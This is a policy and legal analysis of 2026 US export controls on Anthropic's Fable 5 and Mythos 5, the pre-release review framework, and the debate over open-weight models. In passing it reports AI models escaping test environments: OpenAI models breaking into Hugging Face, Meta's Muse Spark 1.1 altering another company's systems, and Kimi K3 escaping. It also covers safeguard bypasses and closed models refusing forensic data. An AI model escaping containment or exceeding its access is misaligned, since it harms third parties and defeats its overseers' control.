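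Anthropic later tested the claim about other models and reported that several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi series, could find the same flaws. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but if it is right, this bypass added almost no risk. The 2025 rule would have lifted controls on a closed model once a sufficiently advanced open one existed, but Lutnick's order included no comparison with open models.

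The government may have worried that a small hole in Fable 5's safeguards was a sign of larger ones. Anthropic expected someone to find a much broader bypass eventually, and it describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model.

Some observers suspected a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to put the same control on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The security researcher Peter Girnus was less sympathetic to Anthropic, arguing that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe that description (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI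 models*).

### How the models came back

Anthropic's staff met officials almost daily for the next two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick sent another letter, which allowed access to Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in its annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The annex covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

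Four days later he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Lutnick said publicly that the government had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with U.S. interests, according to Fortune (2026).

According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's final letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Nobody has published the detailed terms.

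In its own announcement, Anthropic promised government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, staff and computing power for joint research, and help developing a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic also said it had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but that also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

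During the shutdown, Anthropic also updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect information about users' citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). That information might allow the company to obey a similar order in future without cutting off Americans.

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

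### What is an "is informed" letter?

An "is informed" letter is a private notice from BIS telling a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), by the lawyer Brian Egan, explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and that public restrictions often follow.

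Lutnick relied on § 744.22(b) of the EAR. Section 744.22 restricts exports for military-intelligence purposes in certain countries, including China and Russia. Normally an exporter needs a licence only if it knows the item is intended for such a purpose. Paragraph (b) lets BIS require a licence without that knowledge, by informing the exporter that the risk of diversion is unacceptable.

This power covers any item subject to the EAR, whether or not it is on the Commerce Control List. Commerce therefore did not need ECCN 4E091, the unenforced entry for closed weights. That entry would have been of little use anyway because it did not cover hosted access.

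Lutnick also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.

The table compares the order with the control-list entry from 2025.

| | The June 2026 letter | ECCN 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Private; Bloomberg published a copy four days later | BIS published the text for everyone |
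| Products | Two named models | Any closed weights above the threshold, with some exclusions |
| Companies | Anthropic | Every exporter |
| Start | Immediately | Four months after BIS issued it |
| Public comments | None | Invited after BIS issued the rule |
| Exceptions | None until the second letter | Companies from listed countries, if storage was secure |
| How it ended | Another letter | Another published rule |

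A letter is useful in an emergency, since a published rule takes time to write and might draw attention to the problem. But a letter doesn't show other developers where the limit is. As a middle course, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that BIS could publish the technical features that concern the government under 0Y521, a holding category on the control list.

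### No interagency review

In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy Departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said "is informed" letters don't require their formal approval.

Kessler would not confirm a report that the head of Amazon had complained to the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When committee members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, Commerce's AI testing centre. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, it is unclear which finding justified the order.

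Four House members, two from each party, had already questioned the procedure in a letter dated 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that, in their reading, the 2018 Act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. Kessler's answer explains how BIS issues letters under § 744.22(b), but it does not settle whether Commerce could skip those steps when it also relied on the emerging-technology power.

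The members also asked whether open-weight models with the same abilities remained unrestricted.

Egan mainly objects to the order's breadth. Earlier letters typically restricted sales to particular customers, whereas this one covered every foreign national. It also fits badly with § 744.22, which concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, because it covered people who pose no obvious intelligence risk, such as a British accountant.

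Commerce could argue that a ban limited to Chinese and Russian users would be easy to evade, because spies would not give their real nationality when signing up for a chatbot. Mayer Brown accepts that the worry about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities. But the firm knows of no precedent for using that worry to justify a licence requirement covering every country and every purpose.

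### Does answering a prompt export anything?

When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, they receive an answer, but the weights stay on the server. For a licence requirement to apply, Commerce has to identify something subject to the EAR that the user received. Rozenshtein considers whether that could be the weights, the use of the model, or the answer.

Commerce's case is easiest to make for direct access to the weights, but this concerns very few people. Giving a foreign employee in San Francisco that access is probably a release of technology, so the order may have been valid for some of Anthropic's staff. The order was also awkward, because some of those staff might have been needed to fix the safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that such a ban shuts most engineers at the leading laboratories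 out of their own models, since up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, because foreign-born citizens and green card holders are not foreign persons under the rules.

Most of the dispute is about the use of the model. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, makes the fullest case against Commerce. For foreign users inside the United States, the government has to show a deemed export, which requires a *release* of technology or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because such access reveals nothing. A Fable user never sees the weights, the architecture or the code.

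According to the essay, Commerce would probably reply that foreign laboratories can use a model's answers for distillation, as Anthropic has often complained that Chinese laboratories do. If the answers transfer some of what makes the model valuable, giving access to the model may amount to releasing it slowly.

The essay answers that the EAR already deals with a similar problem in ordinary software. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code, the version a computer runs, to something like the source code, yet the deemed export rule does not cover object code. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should create a deemed export when the possibility of laborious reverse engineering does not.

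This argument is good for a Canadian living in Boston, but it doesn't help one in Toronto, because the special treatment of object code applies only to releases inside the United States. Sending object code abroad can be an ordinary export. For users abroad, the better argument is that nobody has sent them the model. The risk of distillation is also a poor reason for a total ban. Distillation takes a huge number of questions, so the risk might justify limits on bulk use, but not a ban on people who ask only a few.

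A model's answer might itself be an export if it gives a foreign user the information needed to build a controlled hacking tool, because the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) define technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using certain items. Rozenshtein considers this arguable. It also avoids the problem of whether anything was released, since the user plainly receives the answer.

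However, Lutnick did not name any controlled items that the models might help someone build, and he restricted the models themselves rather than particular kinds of answers. Most answers have nothing to do with hacking. To justify banning all answers because some are dangerous, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest, which was the fact in dispute.

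### What BIS had told cloud companies

For 17 years BIS had taken a fairly relaxed view of remote access. In a January 2009 opinion on companies that rent out computing power over the internet, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that the EAR did not cover the service, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore did not have to ask customers their nationality. In June 2026 Anthropic had to shut down two models because it could not determine its customers' nationality.

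According to DeButts (2014), BIS decided in a 2011 opinion that foreign technicians' work maintaining a cloud company's servers was not a deemed export of the customers' data, but that letting the technicians see other controlled software or technology could be one. This supports Commerce's position on Anthropic's employees more than its position on Anthropic's customers.

The closest precedent is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). In that case, the provider ran its own software on an American server, and foreign users sent in data and received results, much as they do with a hosted AI model. BIS found "no export of software", even for encryption software that certain foreign governments would have needed a licence to receive.

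Commerce has some room to distinguish the case. In the 2014 opinion, BIS said there "may be export of technology" in such an arrangement, which leaves open the theory about answers. A model can also explain how to do something the user didn't know how to do, whereas most cloud software only processes the user's input. The opinions also address particular facts, and in the 2009 one BIS warned that different facts may lead to different obligations.

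Still, the three opinions were on the BIS website when Lutnick wrote, and companies had relied on them for years. BIS also kept its general position on remote use of software when it wrote new rules on remote access to chips in November 2026.

Congress seems to have shared the older view. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote access to items subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take this as a sign that BIS did not already have that power. The bill is only modest evidence of this, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

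The Harvard Law Review essay also suggests that Anthropic could have used the exclusion for published material. On its own this is weak, since Anthropic had not published the weights. But it creates a difficulty for Commerce. If using Fable 5 really did release the model's technology to each user, then Anthropic had been releasing it to anyone who wanted to subscribe, which is close to the definition of publishing. Commerce would have to argue that access reveals enough to be an export but not enough to be publication. (The argument would not work for Mythos 5, which was never open to the public.)

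### Other powers, and a lawsuit

Commerce can restrict some services even when nothing counts as an export. In the 2009 opinion, BIS warned cloud providers that they would need a licence if they knew their service would directly help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or help with missiles in certain countries. That power fits hosted AI much better than the export rules do, but it depends on what the provider knows about a particular customer, so it could not support a ban on serving everyone.

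The Treasury Department already bars some cloud services to Russia under its sanctions powers. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that those powers would have been an even weaker legal basis for the June 2026 controls, because the emergency-powers statute behind the sanctions protects "informational materials" and a court might decide that a model's answers qualify.

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. The American company, which has employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. A week later Commerce withdrew the requirement, which removed much of what the company had asked the judge to cancel.

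Based on the arguments so far, Commerce had a reasonable case for controlling foreign Anthropic employees' access to the weights, but a poor one for controlling ordinary users' access to the model.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. The request was not a formal order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

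OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly reopened Mythos 5, it announced a limited preview for trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". It said it planned a general release in the coming weeks, and the wider release followed in July. DW quotes the company as saying that "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default.

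OpenAI had not yet released the model, so the delay took nothing away from existing customers, and it required no theory about what counts as an export. But the request came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shutdown, so OpenAI had good reason to take it seriously. In July, a member of Congress asked Kessler how the government could make the next laboratory cooperate with voluntary pre-release reviews. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

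### Why the shutdown worked

The order took effect within hours because Anthropic still controlled access to the models. Anthropic also needed that control to restore service with different safeguards. It put a new filter in front of Fable 5 and sent blocked requests to an older model. It could also look for misuse in past conversations, since it kept Fable customers' data for 30 days.

If Amazon's researchers had instead found the same problem in an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, the developer could have published a safer version but could not have made those people install it. Commerce could not have used the same legal route either, because § 744.22(b) applies only to items subject to the EAR, and published weights normally are not.

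The shutdown showed foreign customers that Washington could cut off a service they depended on. The next day, China's Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with weights that anyone could download, and promoted it as a model without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser present the release as a response to the order. Z.ai must have trained the model well before then, so only the timing and the marketing can have been a response. The marketing made sense, because a letter from Lutnick would not cut off a company in Seoul that ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

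## Did the exemption for open weights hold in 2026?

The export rules still exempted published weights in early December 2026, and the government's new review of advanced models reportedly covered only closed ones. In July, after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, officials considered restricting Chinese models coming into the United States, but the measures they discussed would not have stopped an American company from publishing its own weights.

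### The accusation against Moonshot

On 22 July, six days after the K3 announcement, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had "distilled Anthropic's Fable". ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that he described a covert, industrial-scale operation and separately alleged that Moonshot had used export-restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand.

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, requires only hosted access, so export controls on closed weights do little to prevent it. If whoever trains the new model then publishes its weights, anyone can download a model with some of the abilities that the first developer had kept closed.

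Developers also use distillation for ordinary purposes, such as making a smaller, cheaper version of their own model. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios as saying that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem". He objected to secret, large-scale copying of American companies' technology. *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that he had made a similar complaint in an April memo about foreign companies.

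Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 had learned from Fable 5's answers. The dates make the strongest form of the accusation harder to believe. Because of the June shutdown, ordinary customers had had less than three weeks' access to Fable 5 when Moonshot announced K3. Moonshot could have collected answers for a last round of training in that time, but it could hardly have built a model of K3's size around them. It might also have copied older Claude models over a longer period, but that would be a different accusation.

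A Moonshot executive had denied distillation the day before Kratsios's post and credited K3's gains to its own design. Researchers cited in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also pointed to the lack of evidence and to K3's technical innovations. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the charge and argued that companies in both countries commonly distil models (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). The U.S. government may have had evidence it didn't want to reveal, such as account records from Anthropic, but outsiders could not check its claim.

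### The restrictions officials considered

On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the White House would examine prominent Chinese open-weight models for signs of stolen intellectual property, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). "We have the ability to sanction them," he said. The next day he wrote that both sanctions and Commerce's Entity List would be "on the table" for Chinese companies whose distillation amounted to theft.

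Some officials had wanted to limit Chinese open models for much longer. Unnamed sources told Axios for *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) that the administration had considered four measures in 2025:

- adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List
- publishing a security advisory to discourage American companies from using their models
- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
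- using Commerce's powers over technology supply chains against Chinese open models

Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all four. By July 2026 some of them had left the government, and supporters of restrictions had a new argument in K3.

The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, describes weeks of debate among Bessent, Lutnick and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles. The options included barring American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese developers of open models. After protests from Silicon Valley, the administration backed off "for now" and turned its attention to American models.

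### Models coming in and weights going out

A limit on using K3 in Chicago is legally very different from a limit on sending American weights to Beijing. The table shows the main tool for each purpose.

| Measure | Legal basis | What it would mainly restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to export American weights | The EAR, under the 2018 export control act | Unpublished U.S. weights going abroad |
| Entity List designation | The EAR | U.S. chips, software and technology going to the listed company |
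| Treasury sanctions | Usually the International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Americans' dealings with the sanctioned company |
| Supply-chain rule | Commerce's powers over technology from foreign adversaries, based on the same emergency statute | Use of foreign technology in the United States |
| Procurement rule | The government's power over its own purchases | Use by federal agencies and possibly their contractors |

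Public discussion often confused these tools. Axios described an Entity List designation as effectively cutting off American access to a laboratory's models. ComplexDiscovery more accurately described it as mainly a restriction on exports, reexports and transfers of items subject to U.S. export rules. An American who downloads K3 isn't exporting it, so a designation wouldn't by itself make the download illegal, though it might frighten companies away from Moonshot. A designation also wouldn't stop Moonshot from downloading American open weights, because published weights are outside the EAR.

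Sanctions could do more. The K3 licence lets people download, run and fine-tune the model, but companies that earn a lot by selling hosted access need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and sanctions could prevent a large American hosting company from making one. It is less clear that sanctions could stop someone from downloading the free file, since the emergency-powers statute protects "informational materials" and courts have not decided whether weights qualify. A supply-chain rule would face the same question.

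Procurement rules would avoid much of this difficulty, because the government can tell its suppliers which tools to use without deciding what every start-up may download. They would also address one of the more specific security complaints. In a letter to Lutnick, Senator Cotton's office objected that defence contractors were writing military software with tools from Cursor, which has a coding agent based on Kimi.

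### The industry letter

Nearly 200 start-ups, organised as the Little Tech Association, wrote to President Trump, Lutnick and other officials on 22 July asking them not to ban American access to Chinese open-weight models. They argued that a ban would raise small companies' costs and entrench a few dominant American providers.

Two days later, a group that included much larger companies published a three-page letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas", to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and to pay for shared datasets and testing tools. They wanted officials to deal with unlawful copying through targeted measures and leave ordinary distillation alone. The letter does not mention China or export controls.

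The economic argument was mostly about cost and choice. The signatories emphasised the privacy and independence that NTIA had described, and also that a hospital or small manufacturer could use a cheap, specialised model for routine work and pay for the most advanced closed model only when it needed one. They expected competition among models to spread to cloud services, chips and applications. They gave no figures, so the letter adds little to the evidence from prices and usage.

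On research, they argued that many outsiders can examine an open model, find its flaws and develop safeguards, whereas a closed model can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They also argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

An incident that week supported them. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for sharing open models. Hugging Face said it had used a Chinese open-weight model to help contain the attack because leading American closed models refused to process the forensic data. This is an example of openness helping a defender, but it doesn't show that defenders gain more than attackers overall. A closed provider could also have prevented the refusals by giving trusted security teams a version with fewer filters, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

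The signatories conceded that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Yet they wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". These positions are hard to reconcile, because if officials must wait until a model has caused harm, the people causing it may already have their own copies.

### Who signed, and why

The letter had 25 signatories on 24 July, about 50 a day later and 77 on 28 July. Willison (2026) counted 235 on 2 August in *Open letters about AI development* and credited Microsoft with organising the effort. Microsoft's web page for the letter gave a total of more than 270 on 3 August.

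Many of the first signatories had an obvious commercial interest. Nvidia sells chips for running open models, Meta and Mistral publish models, Hugging Face distributes them, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backs start-ups that would otherwise pay closed providers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* overstates the case in saying that none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's closed models, and Meta had opened its closed Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers two weeks earlier.

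OpenAI and Google signed the letter within days, although both earn money from closed models that compete with open ones. Their signatures are better evidence of broad support than Nvidia's, but signing required little of them because the letter opposed *premature* restrictions and did not call on any company to publish anything. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted the United States to win with both open and proprietary models. Amazon had also signed by early August.

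Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He accepted much of the economic argument but rejected the claim that openness reliably helps defenders more than attackers. He proposed tighter controls on advanced chips, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

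A source close to the administration told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies proposed a ban on open-source models every three to five months, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's denial. The source did not name the laboratories. Anthropic would profit from weaker competition from open models, and Nvidia profits from demand for chips, so neither company was neutral.

### The voluntary review

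Meanwhile, the government was preparing to review advanced models before release. On 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave agencies 60 days to set up the process.

The order directed agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use these tests to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Agencies would also design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model qualified, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The partners would get the model before the public, so the wait for a public release could be longer than 30 days.

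Trump did not distinguish open models from closed ones in the order. He specified that the section on reviews did not authorise a mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models, and "publication" plainly covers releasing weights. But this clause limits agencies only under that section. Another clause preserved their existing powers, and Lutnick soon used Commerce's export powers against Anthropic.

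The distinction appeared in the framework itself, which White House staff presented to companies on 4 August. The administration did not publish it. Outsiders know its contents only from people who attended the meetings or learned about them from others. According to the accounts in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August:

- A covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions.
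- Nothing in the framework restricts open models "once they've been released".
- The model stays in a high-security environment during the review, with detailed access logs and limits on employees' use.
- Officials from several parts of the government take part in the review.

Even the companies may not have had the exact wording. Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026) reported that they had seen and marked up a draft, but that nobody could scan or photograph the final document at the August meeting.

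Accounts also differ slightly on whose models are exempt. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes an exemption for models "made by US companies", while Axios mentions no such limit. The difference has little practical effect because the scheme is voluntary and depends on developers who want to cooperate with Washington. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen."

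The exemption may also be temporary. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models to the review, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. The reported wording would allow this, because it protects models after release and the review takes place before release.

The exemption excuses developers of open models from something that is officially voluntary. But closed developers have a strong reason to take part after what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June, and developers of open models avoid some of that pressure and the delay.

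Companies that work with open weights might lose customers. Some told Nolan (2026), for *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, that buyers could come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. These companies didn't know whether they could submit their own models.

### Should the review cover open models?

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that publishing a model's weights is a business choice and does not make the model safer. His best example is Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet through a misconfiguration during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy thinks that plan should not exempt it from review.

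Researchers he cites say Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. He also describes a Chinese open-weight model that, with its safeguards removed, answered a question about making poliovirus to start a pandemic. That is weaker evidence, because an answer can be wrong or no more useful than what is already in a library.

Opponents of review often argue that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless when users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around closed models' safeguards, through distillation or fine-tuning. That reply is not very convincing, because distillation produces a different model and a provider that offers fine-tuning can monitor how customers use it. A better answer is to test the model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This would show what people could do with the published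 weights.

The best argument for the exemption is that open models lag behind closed ones. The review gives the government up to 30 days with a model, while open models have recently taken roughly four to eight months to catch up. By the time an American open model reaches a dangerous level of hacking ability, officials could already have examined a closed model with the same ability and given trusted partners time to fix the flaws it found, so a second review might add little. The exemption also spares small laboratories a process designed for much larger companies, and Chinese developers would probably not take part in a review even if open models were included.

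This argument justifies a high capability threshold better than an exemption for all open models. Models below the threshold would be exempt from review whether or not their developers published the weights. If an open model exceeded it, early review would be especially valuable, since nobody could withdraw the weights once they were published. The exemption in the January 2025 rule had the same weakness.

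Supporters of the exemption could still reasonably worry that a voluntary review would turn into a requirement to get permission before publishing. MacCarthy calls the present framework voluntary "in name only" and wants the government to ban models that fail its tests. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes heavy regulation, describes the process as a "de facto licensing regime".

Other critics worried about China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same, and thought the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, expected the exemption to help Chinese developers. The benefit is probably small while the review remains voluntary, because their American competitors face no legal burden from it.

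The administration's secrecy about the framework makes all of these arguments harder to settle. On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) released a coalition letter urging Trump to publish the framework. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

### The Accord, Congress and the position in December

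On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

These commitments concern how a company manages itself, so they can also apply to developers of open models, such as Nvidia, a leading American developer of them, and Meta, with its plans for Muse Spark 1.2. But an audit of a company's controls does not limit the publishing of weights, and the Accord did not change the export rules.

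According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House announced on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These standards could narrow the practical difference between open and closed models, for example by requiring particular tests or board approval before any major release. A company that had not signed the Accord could still ignore them.

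The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in Congress, would put oversight of advanced models under a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argues that this work belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Such a law could replace the voluntary review, and its definition of a covered model would determine whether the exemption survived. The Remote Access Security Act would not apply to weights that are already published, because it covers only items subject to the EAR.

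BIS's November rule did not bring published weights under the EAR either. It set new limits on chips in Thailand and on remote access. If Kratsios was right about how Moonshot got its chips, those limits could make it harder for the company to train another model the same way, but K3's weights have been available to download since 27 July.

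## Could export controls limit open-weight models, and at what cost?

An export control could stop an American company from publishing a new model's weights, but could do very little about weights that people have already downloaded. The burden would depend mainly on how many models the control covered. A licence requirement for the rare model that outperforms every existing open-weight model might delay the spread of dangerous abilities by several months. A ban on publishing any weights that might reach China would hinder ordinary research and small businesses, while people in China kept using Chinese models.

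In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". The possible points of intervention range from the sale of chips to the people who use the finished model.

### Before the weights are public

U.S. chip controls make it harder for Chinese companies to train any large model, open or closed. But the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that Chinese companies still bought large volumes of advanced AI chips lawfully and got around the controls by using chips in the cloud. BIS restricted this cloud access in November 2026. Open weights also help Chinese developers cope with the chip shortage. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* explains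 that China cannot match American hardware, so its companies release their models and let developers around the world improve them.

Chip controls still have some effect after a model's weights are published, because running the model takes chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, and holding them in memory would take at least 18 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. That is too many for most individuals, but not for a government or a well-funded criminal group. The November rule lets a data centre provide Chinese customers with the equivalent of about 760 H100s before the exporter needs a licence, enough for roughly 40 copies of K3.

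Before release, security rules can protect weights on the developer's servers from thieves who might post them online. The 2025 rule set such conditions for closed weights stored abroad. These conditions didn't restrict developers who wanted to publish, and the rule may even have encouraged publication. Weights trained on U.S.-controlled chips came under U.S. export law unless the developer published them, so CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that countries facing the chip quotas might turn to open models as an "escape hatch".

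An export control would have to apply before the weights are published, because no rule could keep them from everyone after that. BIS would have to amend its definition of "published", as it did with files for making guns, so that posting certain weights required a licence. Mark and Scher (2025) classify a restriction on open release as an administrative prior restraint, so the government should expect a First Amendment challenge.

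Such a rule would mainly bind American developers. BIS could try to extend it to foreign models trained on American chips, as it did for closed weights in 2025. A French company might comply. A Chinese company that published anyway would risk its supply of American chips, but BIS already restricts that supply.

### After publication

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, neither the developer nor BIS controls the copies. Even if BIS brought published weights back under the EAR, it would still have to find those copies.

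Licence terms don't solve the problem of foreign military use. In 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese military reportedly used one of Meta's Llama models even though its licence prohibited military use. Meta objected that this broke its terms, but an American company could never enforce them against the Chinese army, as The Diplomat's *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI?* (2024) points out.

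BIS could instead require download sites such as Hugging Face to screen their users. A site would have to check each user's identity and nationality, reject some users, and forbid the rest to share the model. Without the ban on sharing, one approved user could supply everyone the site had rejected. Software that automatically downloads a model during installation would stop working for anyone without an approved account. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* describes such checks as "destroying the core of open access". That is accurate, because a model that people cannot freely download or share is no longer open-weight.

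Screening is also unlikely to hold when many people have the file. Suppose a site approves 100,000 people, and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the weights. The chance that nobody does is

(1 − 0.0001)^100,000 ≈ 0.00005

or about 1 in 22,000. With 200 vetted researchers and the same individual risk, the chance of a leak is only about 2%. But small groups leak too. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and someone posted them online about a week later. A developer can also bypass the download sites altogether, as Mistral did when it used BitTorrent.

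Regulating cloud hosting is more promising. Most people who want to use a model as large as K3 have to pay a hosting company, which knows its customers' accounts and can refuse service. A rule for hosts could therefore restore some of the supervision lost when a developer publishes the weights. Stout, who wants the government to abandon export controls that don't work, also thinks officials should focus more on the firms that provide access. Such a rule would not cover people with their own chips, customers of foreign hosts, or the many users whose models are small enough to run on a laptop.

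The U.S. government can restrict a particular foreign user's access to chips, cloud services, money and unpublished technology, even though it can't take away that user's copy of an American open-weight model. This makes misuse harder without affecting anyone else who downloaded the model.

### The case for restricting the most capable weights

A mistaken release is worse than a mistaken delay, because a developer cannot undo publication but can still publish after waiting six months. Officials who are unsure whether a model is dangerous therefore have some reason to wait, even if the model is probably safe.

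The benefit of a delay depends on what else people can download. Withholding an American model weaker than K3 would protect almost nobody. If the model were well ahead of every open one, a delay could keep its abilities from becoming widely available until another developer caught up, which has recently taken about four to eight months. An American developer could plausibly release the weights of such a model, as Meta did with Llama 3.1-405B in 2024.

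Supporters of restrictions also point out that users can remove a model's safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else, and standard tests often missed the change. This is a good reason to test an open model without its safeguards, but not to restrict one that would be harmless even without them.

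Rivals also gain directly from American weights, a danger NTIA raised in *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of its 2024 report. The Llama case shows that the Chinese military was interested in such weights, but it doesn't show that the military gained much from them.

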